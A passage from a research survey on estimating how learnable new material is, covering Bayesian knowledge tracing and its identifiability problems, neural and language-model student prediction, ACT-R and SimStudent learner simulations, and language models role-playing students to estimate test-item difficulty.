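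To score an artifact before anyone has used it, one has to average over the answers a student might give. A wrong answer in the example would lower the estimate to 0.05, and the learning step would bring it back up to 0.24. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives 0.41 × 0.73 + 0.59 × 0.24 = 0.44. The effects of the evidence cancel out, and the expected rise in mastery is exactly

$$(1-L)\,T = 0.70 \times 0.20 = 0.14.$$

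This rise is close to a direct measure of learnability, and it depends on the student. A student who already has a 0.90 chance of knowing the skill would gain only 0.02 from the same exercise. Multiplying the rise by $1-S-G$ gives the expected rise in correct answers, which in the earlier example is from 41% to 51%.

The formula has two weaknesses as a score. It gives every artifact with the same skill label the same value, because $T$ is a parameter of the skill. It also always favours the people who know least. Someone with no knowledge of chess would have $L=0$ for an advanced endgame technique, and so the highest expected gain, but would probably learn nothing. The model cannot represent material that is too hard.

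A fairly simple remedy for the first weakness is to estimate a separate learning rate for each artifact. Pradhan and colleagues built software that does this for different teaching conditions and reports a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best guess. They describe a study of arithmetic practice that varied the colour and spacing of the symbols. Some versions improved students' immediate answers and others improved longer-term learning. In this model, an artifact that prompts correct answers without teaching anything would raise the guess rate or lower the slip rate without changing $T$.

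### Same answers, different amounts of learning

The score is only as good as the estimates of $T$ and the prior, which are surprisingly hard to get right. In *Identifiability*, Beck and Chang (2007) constructed three sets of parameters that predict the same average performance at every stage of practice. The last three rows of this table follow from those parameters.

| | Little guessing | Some guessing | Much guessing |
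|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Slip | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Guess | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Chance that the first answer is correct | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Expected rise in mastery from one practice | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a correct second answer after a correct first | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

On the left, more than half the students knew the skill from the start. On the right, almost nobody did, and the early correct answers were luck. The expected rise in mastery is more than twice as large on the right, although a graph of average scores would look the same. Beck and Chang calculate that an average student would need 24 practice opportunities to reach mastery under the left-hand parameters and 32 under the right-hand ones. (The printed parameters actually seem to give 21 and 29, but the gap is the same.)

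van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, explains where the ambiguity comes from. With prior $L_0$, the average share of correct answers after $j$ practice opportunities is

$$1 - S - (1-S-G)(1-L_0)(1-T)^j.$$

The prior and the guess rate appear only in the product $(1-S-G)(1-L_0)$, which is about 0.42 in all three columns. A higher guess rate can therefore offset a lower prior. The expected rise in correct answers contains the same product, so it is about 0.04 in every column. Scoring artifacts by expected correct answers instead of expected mastery avoids this particular ambiguity.

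Another way to resolve the ambiguity is to look at individual students. If nobody guesses, a student who gets the first question right must know the skill and will get the next one right 95% of the time, compared with 58% if guessing is common. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, show that under mild conditions the full sequences of answers determine the parameters uniquely, so the ambiguity arises only from averaging across students.

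They argue that the real difficulty is instead what they call *semantic model degeneracy*. If people don't learn the way the model assumes, the parameters that fit best may contradict their names. For example, when the guess and slip rates add up to more than 1, a correct answer lowers the estimate that the student knows the skill. *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles* (Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, 2024) reports that the usual fitting algorithm can also return several viable sets of parameters, and derives limits on the values it should accept.

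A fitted learning rate can be far wrong, as Beck and Chang's data show. They used records from 360 children reading aloud to a computer and treated each of 3,532 English words as a separate skill. An ordinary fit gave 918 of the words a learning rate of 0.002 or less. By these estimates, a child would need 302 exposures to master "bought" and 22,313 to master "twist". When Beck and Chang included prior beliefs about plausible values in the fit, the estimates fell to 24 exposures for "bought" and 15 for "twist".

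Yet the two models predicted the answers of new children almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.614 without the prior beliefs and 0.620 with them. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. A model can therefore predict answers about as well as other models and still be far off about how quickly people learn, which is the quantity needed to score an artifact.

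Forgetting rates have a similar problem. In *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026) fitted a forgetting rate for each of 39 topics to the records of 25,000 students on Junyi Academy, an online learning site. The fitted rates largely measured how often students got a topic wrong. They had a rank correlation of 0.83 with topic difficulty, and the correlation survived when Kostanian and Beklaryan shuffled the order of each student's answers, which removes any information about forgetting. They then used the real practice schedule to simulate students who forget every topic equally fast, and the fitted rates still had a correlation of 0.72 with difficulty.

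The students did forget, as their accuracy fell from 75% within an hour of their last practice to 59% after more than thirty days. But only 2.4% of answers followed a gap of a day or more, so these had little influence on the fit. Kostanian and Beklaryan conclude that more data of the same kind would not solve the problem, and that someone would have to plan the practice schedule, with rest periods and stretches of work on a single topic. The same reasoning applies to learning rates, since a planned comparison of two groups reveals more about what an artifact teaches than a much larger set of ordinary usage records.

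### Recurrent and attention-based models

Bayesian knowledge tracing summarizes a student's answers on a skill as one probability. *Deep knowledge tracing* (2015) replaced that probability with a long list of numbers, which a recurrent neural network updates after each answer. A single network covers all the skills, so practice with fractions can change its predictions about ratios. Attention-based models, such as SAKT (2019), predict an answer directly from the student's earlier ones, weighting each by its learned relevance to the new question, instead of keeping a running summary.

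Neural models such as deep knowledge tracing usually predict learners' answers better than the Bayesian model does. On 2017 data from ASSISTments, a mathematics website for schools, Kostanian and Beklaryan measured an AUC of 0.697 for deep knowledge tracing and 0.627 for the Bayesian model. Pradhan and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which the gap narrowed on several datasets once the Bayesian model allowed for forgetting.

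The drawback is that nobody can interpret the list of numbers. No entry is the probability that a student can add fractions, and there is no learning rate to look up. An artifact score therefore has to come from the network's predictions. One could add the artifact to a student's history and compare the predicted success on a set of test questions before and after, averaging over the possible answers as in the worked example. The score would reflect whatever improvement usually followed such material in the training data, regardless of the cause. If teachers tended to explain a topic in class during the same week, the score would include the effect of their teaching.

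Some researchers have tried to match the accuracy of neural networks while keeping readable parameters. *Optimizing Bayesian Knowledge Tracing with Neural Network Parameter Generation* uses a network to produce the parameters of an ordinary Bayesian model. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* extends the Bayesian model and infers from the answers which questions belong to the same skill. Its predictions came within 0.04 AUC of the best models on seven of eight datasets. Readable parameters can still have the problems described above, so someone would have to check that the learning rates measure how quickly people learn.

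### Specialised models against language models

All the models so far learn from records of answers, and most don't use the text of the questions. A language model can, which might help it predict how a student will do. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, using data from Eedi, an online mathematics platform. They trained specialised models on data from 12,800 students and tested all the models on 1,600 others. Each model received at least ten of a student's answers before predicting the next 40, one at a time. Students answered 66.5% of the test questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been 66.5% accurate.

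| Model | Accuracy | Time per student | Yearly cost for 100,000 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues' own tracing model | 72.8% | under 0.25 seconds | under $2 |
| SAKT | 72.7% | under 0.25 seconds | under $2 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 71.8% | under 0.25 seconds | under $2 |
| Llama-1B, further trained on the student data | 71.0% | 27 minutes | $11,991 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% | 2 minutes | $1,230 |
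| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% | 55 minutes | $24,741 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% | 3 seconds | $2,322 |

The specialised models were more accurate, faster and cheaper than the language models, although the two slowest language models ran without a graphics card. The accuracy result is limited because only the students in the test were new, and the specialised models had already trained on an average of about 120 answers to each question. The untrained language models had only the text and one student's history. Llama-1B, a very small model, was almost as accurate as the specialised models after training on the same records, so access to past answers seems to account for most of the gap. The language models were also small or cheap even by the standards of the time, so the experiment doesn't show how well a leading model would do.

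Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational ASSIST*, tested larger language models on a wider range of tasks. Their dataset, FoundationalASSIST, contains 1.7 million answers by 5,000 students to 3,395 mathematics problems, along with the text of each problem and what the student wrote. One problem asks how many batches of spice mix a cook can make from 9 cups of chili powder if each batch takes ¾ of a cup. The answer is 12, and a student who writes 27 has probably multiplied 9 by 3 and ignored the rest of the fraction, a clue that is lost if the dataset records only that the answer was wrong.

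Four language models, with 70 to 120 billion parameters, attempted six tasks without any extra training.

| Task | Range across the four models | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a student will be right | 52.3–56.2% | 51.3% |
| Predict the student's exact answer | 35.5–44.3% | depends on question type |
| Pick the harder of two problems | 63.7–68.6% | 50% |
| Pick the problem that better separates strong from weak students | 31.1–46.9% | 50% |
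| Pick the most common wrong answer | 35.5–47.9% | 35.8% |
| Pick the least common wrong answer | 20.5–39.7% | 35.8% |

The student answers that the models predicted exactly were mostly correct ones. When a student's answer was wrong, the models predicted it only 4% to 14% of the time. Llama 3.3 overestimated students the most. It predicted the outcome correctly for 85% of the questions that students got right but only 13% of those they got wrong. An artifact score based on such a model would rate nearly everything as easy.

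Giving the models 400 earlier answers instead of 50 did not noticeably improve their predictions of who would answer correctly. But the test was unusually hard. Worden and colleagues usually took one success and one failure from each run of ten problems by the same student, so knowing that a student was generally strong helped little. This makes the 56% here hard to compare with the 73% on Eedi, which came from ordinary sequences of answers.

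In *ConceptKT*, Kang, Tang and Yen (2026) had models predict which concepts a student would lack. Their dataset has 4,048 worked solutions by six students. From a list of 55 concepts, experts labelled those each solution required and any the student was missing. In one problem, a welder must build a cubic tank from flat metal sheets. A student divided the tank's volume by the area of a sheet, and the experts marked volume and area calculation as missing.

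In a study of six students, the language model Llama-4 was better than five specialised models at predicting whether students would answer correctly, reaching 73.9% against 69.3% for the best of the five. With so few students, the specialised models had little to train on. The students got 75% of all the questions right, so always predicting a correct answer might have done as well as any of the models.

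Predicting the missing concepts was much harder. The best score was 17.4%, from DeepSeek-R1, where 100% means no misses or false alarms on any concept. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 2.2% with a student's full history, 10.9% with only answers on the same concepts, and 12.8% with up to 30 of the most similar answers. This may partly explain why longer histories were of so little use in FoundationalASSIST, since most of what they add is irrelevant to the next question.

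### A strategy that nobody has practised

Suppose a chess engine finds a new way to play a rook endgame, and someone wants to know whether club players could learn it. No one has answered questions about the new method, so there is no data for estimating a learning rate. The method also has no skill label.

The learning rate for a skill such as "rook endgames" describes the ideas people have already practised under that label. Using it to score new ideas would give every new idea in rook endgames the same score, however simple or baffling the idea was.

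A language model could provide finer labels. *Incorporating Cognitive Load and Knowledge Transfer for Multi-Domain Knowledge Tracing* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses one to list each question's concepts and their prerequisites, and the same procedure can add concepts missing from the original list. For the rook strategy, the prerequisites might include cutting off the enemy king. A tracing model could then estimate whether a particular player already knows them, which would help with material that is too hard. The estimate wouldn't show how hard it is to get from the prerequisites to the new idea.

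Tracing models do poorly on new questions with few answers. *CaRe-KT* (Mohammadi, Berahmand and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by retrieving the histories of other learners who faced related questions. This should work well for a new fork puzzle, since people have solved thousands of others, but there are fewer related histories to retrieve when a strategy is unlike what people already know.

The alternative is to test people, and the Bayesian model can estimate roughly how many are needed. With the prior, slip and guess rates from the worked example, 51% of people practising a strategy with a learning rate of 0.20 would answer a test question correctly after one practice opportunity, compared with 43% of those practising one with a rate of 0.05. An experiment would need about 720 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. After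 five practice opportunities, the figures would be 74% and 52%, and about 73 people per group would be enough. Testing that many people is practical for a few promising strategies but not for thousands. The model fitted to the results can then estimate how much players with a different prior would gain, if their learning rate is the same.

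## Simulating the process by which a person acquires a skill

Knowledge tracing cannot supply a learning rate for a new strategy, but another kind of model simulates the learning process. It starts with specified knowledge, studies examples, attempts problems, receives corrections and revises its rules. The simulation produces the learning rate, so it does not have to be supplied in advance, and the model can in principle score an idea that no person has ever practised.

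### Facts and rules in ACT-R

Many of these models draw on *cognitive architectures*, which are programs that specify the parts of the mind that stay the same from task to task, such as how memories fade and how a person chooses between actions. The modeller then adds the knowledge a particular task requires. One of the best known is ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and others have developed over several decades. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes ACT-R's separate modules for perception, movement, goals and memory for facts. Each module puts its current contents in a buffer, and a central system responds to patterns in the buffers.

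*ACT* (Anderson, 1996) divides knowledge into facts, which are *chunks* such as "3 × 4 = 12", and skills, which are made of *production rules*. Each rule pairs a condition with an action, such as "if the left side of the equation is a variable divided by a number, then multiply both sides by that number". Someone can know a fact about rook endgames and still lack the rule that brings it to mind in the right position.

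Each chunk has an *activation*, which rises with practice and falls with time. If a person practised a chunk $n$ times, and $t_j$ is the number of seconds since practice $j$, the base-level activation is

$$B = \ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j^{-d},$$

where $d$ is the decay rate, usually 0.5. For a chunk practised 10 and 100 seconds ago, the two terms are $10^{-0.5} = 0.316$ and $100^{-0.5} = 0.100$, so the activation is $\ln(0.416) = -0.88$. The full theory adds a boost from whatever the person is attending to, plus random noise.

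Activation determines both the chance of recalling a chunk and the time it takes:

$$P(\text{recall}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(B-\tau)/s}}, \qquad \text{time} = F e^{-B}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the activation at which recall succeeds half the time, $s$ is the amount of noise, and $F$ converts activation into seconds. With $\tau = -1$, $s = 0.4$ and $F = 1$, the example gives the following results.

| Practice history | Activation | Chance of recall | Time to recall |
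|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 100 seconds ago | −0.88 | 58% | 2.4 seconds |
| The same, plus another practice now and a 10-second wait | −0.45 | 80% | 1.6 seconds |
| The same two practices, an hour later | −3.41 | under 1% | 30 seconds, if at all |

Production rules have a separate quantity, *utility*, which governs the choice when several rules could apply (*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, 2026). Anyone who scores artifacts with ACT-R also has to state which version they used. According to *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial by an outsider to the field, important definitions, including the decay rate, change from one publication to the next without explanation.

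### Practice schedules computed from the model

With a fixed decay rate, the activation equation fails to reproduce one of the best-established findings about memory, which is that people retain more when they spread practice out. Pavlik and Anderson (2003), in *An ACT-R Model of the Spacing Effect*, gave each practice its own decay rate, and their later *Practice and forgetting effects on vocabulary memory* (2005) fitted the model to data from people learning Japanese vocabulary. The decay rate of practice $j$ depends on $m_j$, the chunk's activation just before that practice:

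$$d_j = a + c\,e^{m_j}.$$

If the chunk is still highly active, the new practice fades fast. Suppose $a$ and $c$ are both 0.2, and the test comes 10,000 seconds after the second of two practices. If the practices were 10 seconds apart, the second practice has a decay rate of 0.33 and the activation at the test is −1.57. If they were 1,000 seconds apart, the decay rate is 0.25 and the activation is −1.37, so spacing helps. With a fixed decay rate of 0.5, activation is slightly higher after the 10-second gap (−3.91) than after the 1,000-second gap (−3.94).

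Pavlik and Anderson then used the model to schedule people's practice. In *An ACT-R Model of Memory Applied to Finding the Optimal Schedule* (2004), a program repeatedly calculated the activation of every word pair, tested the learner on the pair with the lowest activation, and updated its estimate of how hard that pair was for that learner. Each participant studied 60 Japanese or 90 Spanish words over 360 trials and took a test two days later. The program scheduled a third of each participant's words. Another third were spaced as widely as possible, and the rest followed the schedule the program had computed for the previous participant's words.

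People recalled 81.8% of the words on their own computed schedule, 79.8% of the widely spaced words and 72.6% of those on someone else's schedule. The computed schedule's advantage over wide spacing was not statistically significant, but the nine-point gap between a person's own schedule and someone else's shows that the timing had to suit the particular learner and word. The program also shifted practice to the hard words. Under wide spacing, people tended to miss the same words in the second session that they had often missed in the first, with a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.13 under the computed schedule.

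A revised method also counted the time lost to failures, since a learner who forgets a word has to study it again. It scheduled practice of each word at the interval that gave the most long-term gain per second. *Using a Model to Compute the Optimal Schedule of Practice* (Pavlik and Anderson, 2008) reports large and significant benefits for both recall and speed. In *Using optimally selected drill practice to train basic facts* (2008), students who drilled the components of Chinese characters on such a schedule later learned characters containing those components more easily. This result is closer to learnability than recall of the drilled items would be, because the characters were new.

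A memory model can fit the data well and still lead to the wrong study schedule. *Optimizing Memory Retention with Cognitive Models* compared Pavlik and Anderson's model with a rival that explains the spacing effect differently. Both fitted the experimental results, but they made opposite predictions about the best way to space study sessions. Only an experiment comparing the schedules could show which prediction was right.

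### How SimStudent learns a rule

Activation explains how well a person retains something but not where a new rule comes from. ACT-R models usually start with written instructions in memory. General-purpose rules interpret these instructions, and practice compiles the steps into faster, more specific rules. Weitekamp, MacLellan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* that this compilation mostly explains how people speed up. A pupil learning algebra also has to acquire rules from worked examples, and often gets them wrong at first.

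SimStudent, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, models how a person acquires a skill. It works inside tutoring software built for pupils, which marks each step and shows the next one on request. Each rule SimStudent learns has three parts: what information to attend to, when the rule applies and how to produce the action. In *A Computational Model of How Learner Errors Arise from Weak Prior Knowledge*, Matsuda, Lee and colleagues (2009) use the equation $x/3 = 5$ to explain where errors come from.

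SimStudent has no rule for this equation, so it requests a hint, and the tutor demonstrates "multiply both sides by 3". SimStudent records which part of the screen supplied the information, here the left side of the equation. It then searches its built-in operations for a sequence that would produce the demonstrated step. If one of these operations is "get the denominator", it can learn to multiply both sides by the denominator. If it only has a weaker operation, "get the first number", it learns to multiply both sides by the first number on the left, which also fits the demonstration.

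If the next equation is $4x = 2$, the rule about denominators cannot run because there is no denominator. The weaker rule finds the 4 and multiplies both sides by it, and the tutor marks the step wrong. SimStudent now has a positive and a negative example, so it searches for a condition that separates them, such as the presence of a fraction on the left. The narrower rule correctly does not apply to $4x = 2$, but on $3/x = -4$ it still multiplies by 3 instead of $x$. Real pupils also multiply by the wrong number in this way, and it was the most common error in the records of 71 algebra students, with 73 instances.

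Matsuda and colleagues trained one version of SimStudent with strong operations and one with weak ones, on 12 sets of up to 20 problems. On 11 test problems, the strong version's final scores averaged 82% and the weak version's 66%. The weak version also learned more slowly and made as many as 22 errors that a student had made at the same step, while the strong version made hardly any. The weak version sometimes learned substitutes for operations it lacked. For example, it had no operation for finding the coefficient of $4x$, but it learned to divide $4x$ by its first letter, which gives 4.

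The match with students' errors is less impressive than it looks, because Matsuda and colleagues chose the weak operations after examining errors in the same records. The experiment shows that a few shallow habits can account for many different mistakes, but not that anyone could have chosen those habits in advance for a subject whose typical errors were still unknown.

### Apprentice Learner and two experiments on people

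The Apprentice Learner framework generalizes SimStudent's design so that researchers can swap learning mechanisms. *How-learning* finds a calculation that explains a demonstrated step. *Where-learning* identifies the parts of the screen where the calculation can apply, so a rule learned in the right-hand column of an addition problem can transfer to the other columns. *When-learning* uses correct and incorrect attempts to decide whether the rule should fire. In *Evaluating Alternative Training Interventions Using Personalized Computational Models of Learning* (2024), if several rules could fire, the program picks the one with the highest expected reward, counting each success as +1 and each failure as −1.

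In *Model Human Learners*, MacLellan (2025) used the framework to simulate two experiments that other researchers had run on people. In the first, 79 students practised 48 fraction problems. One group worked through them in blocks, with all the additions before the multiplications, and the other saw them in random order. MacLellan created a simulated student for each real one with usable data and gave it the same problems in the same order.

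Mixing the problems made people do worse during practice but better on the final test, and the simulation reproduced both effects. During practice, mixing multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.50 for people and 0.40 for the simulated students. On the test, it multiplied them by 2.35 for people and 7.75 for the simulated students, so the simulation greatly exaggerated the benefit. The simulated students also made errors on every first problem, compared with 54% for people, because they started with no knowledge of fractions.

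In the second experiment, 202 people recruited online had to discover an unstated rule for filling in a box, using only right-or-wrong feedback. Prior knowledge helped little on the hard problems, so the people and the program started at about the same level. For one group, only the correct rule gave a whole number, while for the other, wrong rules did too.

| Hard problems answered correctly | People | Simulated students |
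|---|---|---|
| Only the correct rule gives a whole number | 19.1% | 19.6% |
| Wrong rules also give whole numbers | 8.8% | 10.0% |

The original experimenters thought the first kind of problem helped because whole numbers are easier to calculate with. Fractions are no harder than whole numbers for the program, yet it showed the same effect. MacLellan suggests that the first kind helps because it allows fewer plausible explanations. In one of the ambiguous problems, 7 − 3, 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 all give the required 4, but only 7 − 3 follows the correct rule. Weitekamp and colleagues' 2021 paper has a similar example from algebra. A learner who sees $2x + 2x$ become $4x$ may conclude that the rule is to multiply the coefficients, and will then turn $5x + 3x$ into $15x$.

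The simulation shows that ease of calculation isn't needed to produce the effect, though it may still contribute in people. The idea about ambiguity also suggests teaching a machine's strategy with examples that only one simple idea explains. A tracing model that uses only skill labels could not have led to this advice.

MacLellan didn't fit the model to the human results, which makes the agreement more convincing. But those results were already published, and the two experiments test only three predictions about direction. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The close match in the second table is stronger evidence, although it comes from a single task.

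### Learning from tens of examples

Simulated learners also come much closer to people in how much practice they need. In a second paper, *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning*, Weitekamp, MacLellan and colleagues (2025) counted how many problems each of several programs needed before its average error fell below 10%.

| Learner | Fractions | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Deep reinforcement learning with demonstrations | 11,315 | 9,496 |
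| Decision tree with demonstrations | 1,944 | 7,816 |
| How-learning, with where and when combined | 17 | 270 |
| Separate how-, where- and when-learning | 20 | 19 |
| People | about 9–14 | no data |

Separating the mechanisms made little difference for fractions, but it cut the number of addition problems from 270 to 19, because a rule learned in one column could also apply to the next.

The comparison with people depends on two choices. Weitekamp and colleagues shifted the human curve by six problems to allow for earlier schooling. They also gave the simulated learners the operations each task needed, such as adding and multiplying for fractions, and in the addition task every demonstration indicated which numbers to use. The reinforcement learner had to pick each answer from a long list of possible numbers instead of calculating it. In an earlier experiment, reinforcement learners given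 suitable operations still needed thousands of attempts, so the supplied operations explain only part of the gap. Past the 10% mark, the simulated learners improved faster than the students did.

### Simulated data for knowledge tracing

A simulated learner can supply a learning rate for a knowledge tracing model that lacks one. In *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students*, Zhang and MacLellan (2021) had 30 simulated students practise fractions. They fitted Bayesian knowledge tracing separately to the simulated students' answers and to real students' answers, then compared the parameters for 14 skills. The learning rates correlated at about 0.65, but the guess and slip rates showed no notable correlation. The prior was close to zero for every simulated skill because the simulated students started with no knowledge of fractions.

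The correlation shows only that the skills simulated students learn faster tend to be the ones real students learn faster. Zhang and MacLellan conclude from it that the two groups learn at similar rates, but a correlation doesn't show that. With just 14 skills, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Even a rough ranking of which skills are quicker to learn would be useful for new material.

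The simulation also helped Zhang and MacLellan find a bug in the tracing software, which was marking skills as mastered while the simulated students still made many errors. Each answer was updating the estimates for every skill in that type of problem, instead of only the skill the student had used. Summer-school workshops had used the software for two years without anyone noticing the bug.

### The cost of hand-built knowledge

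The designers of a simulated learner have to decide what it knows before it starts learning. Li, Matsuda and colleagues, in *A Machine Learning Approach for Automatic Student Model Discovery*, explain that SimStudent needs a list of features it can recognize and a list of operations it can perform. These lists largely determine what it finds easy. For example, fraction problems are easier for a learner that starts with the operation "get the denominator" than for one that starts with "get the first number". The lists can also lead to mistakes that no person would make. MacLellan, Matsuda and Koedinger, in *Toward a reflective SimStudent*, report that simulated learners sometimes generalize in ways that the people they model never do.

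Researchers can adjust a simulated student's starting knowledge until its early answers match those of a real student. MacLellan points out that this requires human data, which a designer lacks when the material is new.

The range of subjects is also narrow. *TutorGym* (Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan, 2025) connects 223 sets of exercises from existing tutoring software to a common interface, so researchers can test simulated learners on all of them. That is far more than the handful available before, but in every set the software can check each step as soon as the learner takes it, and few skills outside a classroom offer such feedback.

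A simpler kind of simulation represents the learner by levels of proficiency instead of rules. *CANINE* (2026), which coaches visually impaired people to work with a robot guide dog, tested its teaching method on simulated learners whose proficiency at each sub-skill rises with practice and falls with disuse or fatigue. Such learners are easy to build for almost any subject and can help compare practice schedules. But they cannot misunderstand an example, so they cannot reveal that an explanation is confusing.

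### What studying a superhuman strategy would take

To learn the chess engine's new way to play a rook endgame, a simulated club player would first need to see the board as a club player does. The raw position lists which piece is on which square, whereas a person notices that a king is cut off or a pawn has a clear path. The model would need to start with those features or have a way to learn them. SimStudent has learned some structure of this kind in algebra, such as how terms and coefficients make up an expression, but a chess position contains many more relationships that might matter.

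More features make the search for an explanation much harder. With two operations and four numbers, as in a fraction problem, there are 32 ways to apply one operation to an ordered pair of numbers. Combining those results and the original numbers in pairs gives about 2,600 possibilities at the second level. With ten operations and 20 features, there are 4,000 possibilities at the first level and about 160 million at the second. Existing programs usually stop after one to three levels. A person considers only a few promising ideas, so the model would need a similar way to choose which ideas to try.

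Feedback is another obstacle, because a quiet rook move may not help until 20 moves later, whereas a tutor marks each fraction step at once. An engine could grade every move immediately, but a player studying alone wouldn't have that help, and the grade wouldn't explain the move's purpose. The model would also have to divide a plan into stages, such as restricting the king before advancing the pawn. Some simulated learners have a fourth mechanism that groups rules into subtasks. Half the users of one such learner, AI2T, taught it a mathematical procedure perfectly with 14 to 21 problems. A club player may also forget an idea within a week, but the Apprentice Learner models described here do not forget, so the model would need something like ACT-R's memory.

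The hardest problem is choosing the starting knowledge fairly. A designer who already understands the engine's strategy could give the simulated player a feature that makes the strategy easy to learn, and the score would then reflect that choice. If the designer leaves out a feature that real players have, the simulated player will fail on a strategy that people could learn. One safeguard would be to take the features from ordinary chess textbooks and finalize them before anyone looks at the new strategy. The designer could then check the model by comparing how quickly it and real club players learn older endgame techniques.

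Until someone does this, simulated learners are better for comparing ways of teaching a strategy than for judging whether people could learn it at all. The experiments with people support that narrower use, since the fraction model correctly predicted which order of problems would teach more, but its estimate of how much more was far off.

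## Language models that play the part of students

SimStudent can fail in a new subject because nobody has given it the right features and operations. A language model doesn't need to be given these, and it can read almost any question, explanation or annotated chess game and reply like a twelve-year-old. But it can usually solve the problem already, so the designer has to hold knowledge back instead of supplying it.

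Researchers have tried five ways to make language models play the part of students. The simplest is to prompt a model to answer as a student of a given skill level. Another is to pool the answers of many models, letting weak models stand in for weak students. *Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on records of real students. *Unlearning* trains a model to lose part of its knowledge, which researchers can then teach it again. Finally, a designer can specify a knowledge state, which lists what the simulated student can and cannot do.

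Most studies use these simulated students to estimate how hard test questions are. Testing organizations have good data on how hard people find their questions, so difficulty is the easiest area in which to check whether the imitation works.

### Item response theory

Testing organizations usually estimate difficulty with *item response theory*, a family of statistical models in which the chance of a correct answer depends on both the student and the question. The one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, puts a student's ability $\theta$ and a question's difficulty $b$ on the same scale:

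$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A student with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on a question of difficulty 2. Unlike knowledge tracing, the model assumes that ability stays fixed throughout the test.

A question's difficulty can be estimated from simulated answers in the same way as from real ones. Suppose 100 simulated students of ability 0 attempt two questions. If 80 answer question A correctly, its difficulty is $-\ln(80/20) = -1.39$. If 30 answer question B correctly, its difficulty is $-\ln(30/70) = 0.85$. The formula predicts that students of ability 1 will answer A correctly 92% of the time and B 54% of the time. When the students differ in ability, a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the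 full set of answers most probable.

The method needs some wrong answers. If all 100 simulated students get a question right, its estimated difficulty goes to minus infinity, and this happens on many questions when the model playing the students is too good at the test.

More elaborate versions add parameters. One parameter sets how sharply each question separates strong students from weak ones. Another sets a minimum probability of a correct answer, because a student who knows nothing still gets a four-option question right about a quarter of the time by guessing. *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026) used a version with this minimum and trained a language model to reproduce students' errors at several levels of ability. The paper then estimated the difficulty of new questions from the probabilities the model gave to each option.

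### A simulated mathematics class

In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) prompted ten open models to play students in grades 4, 8 and 12. The models answered 631 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US programme that publishes how often a representative sample of students answers each question correctly. Each simulated class of 300 had 25% of its students at the lowest of four skill levels, 35% at the second, 25% at the third and 15% at the top.

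When Acquaye and colleagues asked the models what percentage of students would answer correctly, the estimates barely correlated with the real percentages (−0.14 to 0.14). When the models instead role-played students one at a time, the share of the simulated class that answered correctly correlated much better with the real share, at 0.42 to 0.78 depending on the model and grade. Averaging three of the best models gave correlations of 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. Those three seem to have been the best on the same questions, so the average of all ten models, 0.72 to 0.74, is a fairer guide to what to expect on a new test.

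Models that were worse at mathematics often simulated students better. Gemma-2-27B answered 74% of the questions correctly when solving them itself, and its simulated class reached a correlation of 0.78 in grade 12, while Qwen2.5-32B answered 93% correctly and reached only 0.51. One explanation is that a weaker model makes real mistakes and doesn't have to fake them. But skill can't be the only reason, because Llama-3-8B was almost as accurate as Gemma-3-27B (81% and 83%), yet its correlations were around 0.43, compared with more than 0.70 for the Gemma model. The models that simulated students best were all from the Gemma family, so something else about them may matter as much as their weakness at mathematics.

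Giving the simulated students varied first names in the prompts raised the correlation in grade 4 from 0.62 to 0.72. Acquaye and colleagues could not tell whether the names helped by making the prompts more specific or by activating stereotypes about who is good at mathematics.

The simulated students' most popular wrong answer matched the real students' on only 31% to 47% of questions. A four-option question has three wrong answers, so guessing among them would match a third of the time, not the 20% to 25% that Acquaye and colleagues give as the chance rate. By that measure, the worst models did no better than chance. A simulated class like this can be used to flag hard questions, but not to predict what students will misunderstand.

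### Medical examinations

Medical licensing questions are harder to rank, partly because their writers follow guidelines that remove wordiness and accidental clues. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, used 667 retired questions from the USMLE, the US licensing examination for doctors, and 528 from the PANCE, the equivalent for physician assistants. Thirteen open models answered the questions without playing weaker candidates. Six of them also judged which of two questions was harder, with about 40 comparisons per question.

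Xiong and colleagues turned the comparisons into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same formula as the Rasch model but with a second question in place of the student. They then predicted the difficulty of questions they had set aside. The table gives the rank correlations between these predictions and the questions' difficulty for real candidates.

| Information used | USMLE | PANCE |
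|---|---|---|
| Length and other surface features | 0.228 | 0.100 |
| Surface features and models' examination answers | 0.379 | 0.403 |
| Surface features and pairwise judgments | 0.425 | 0.450 |
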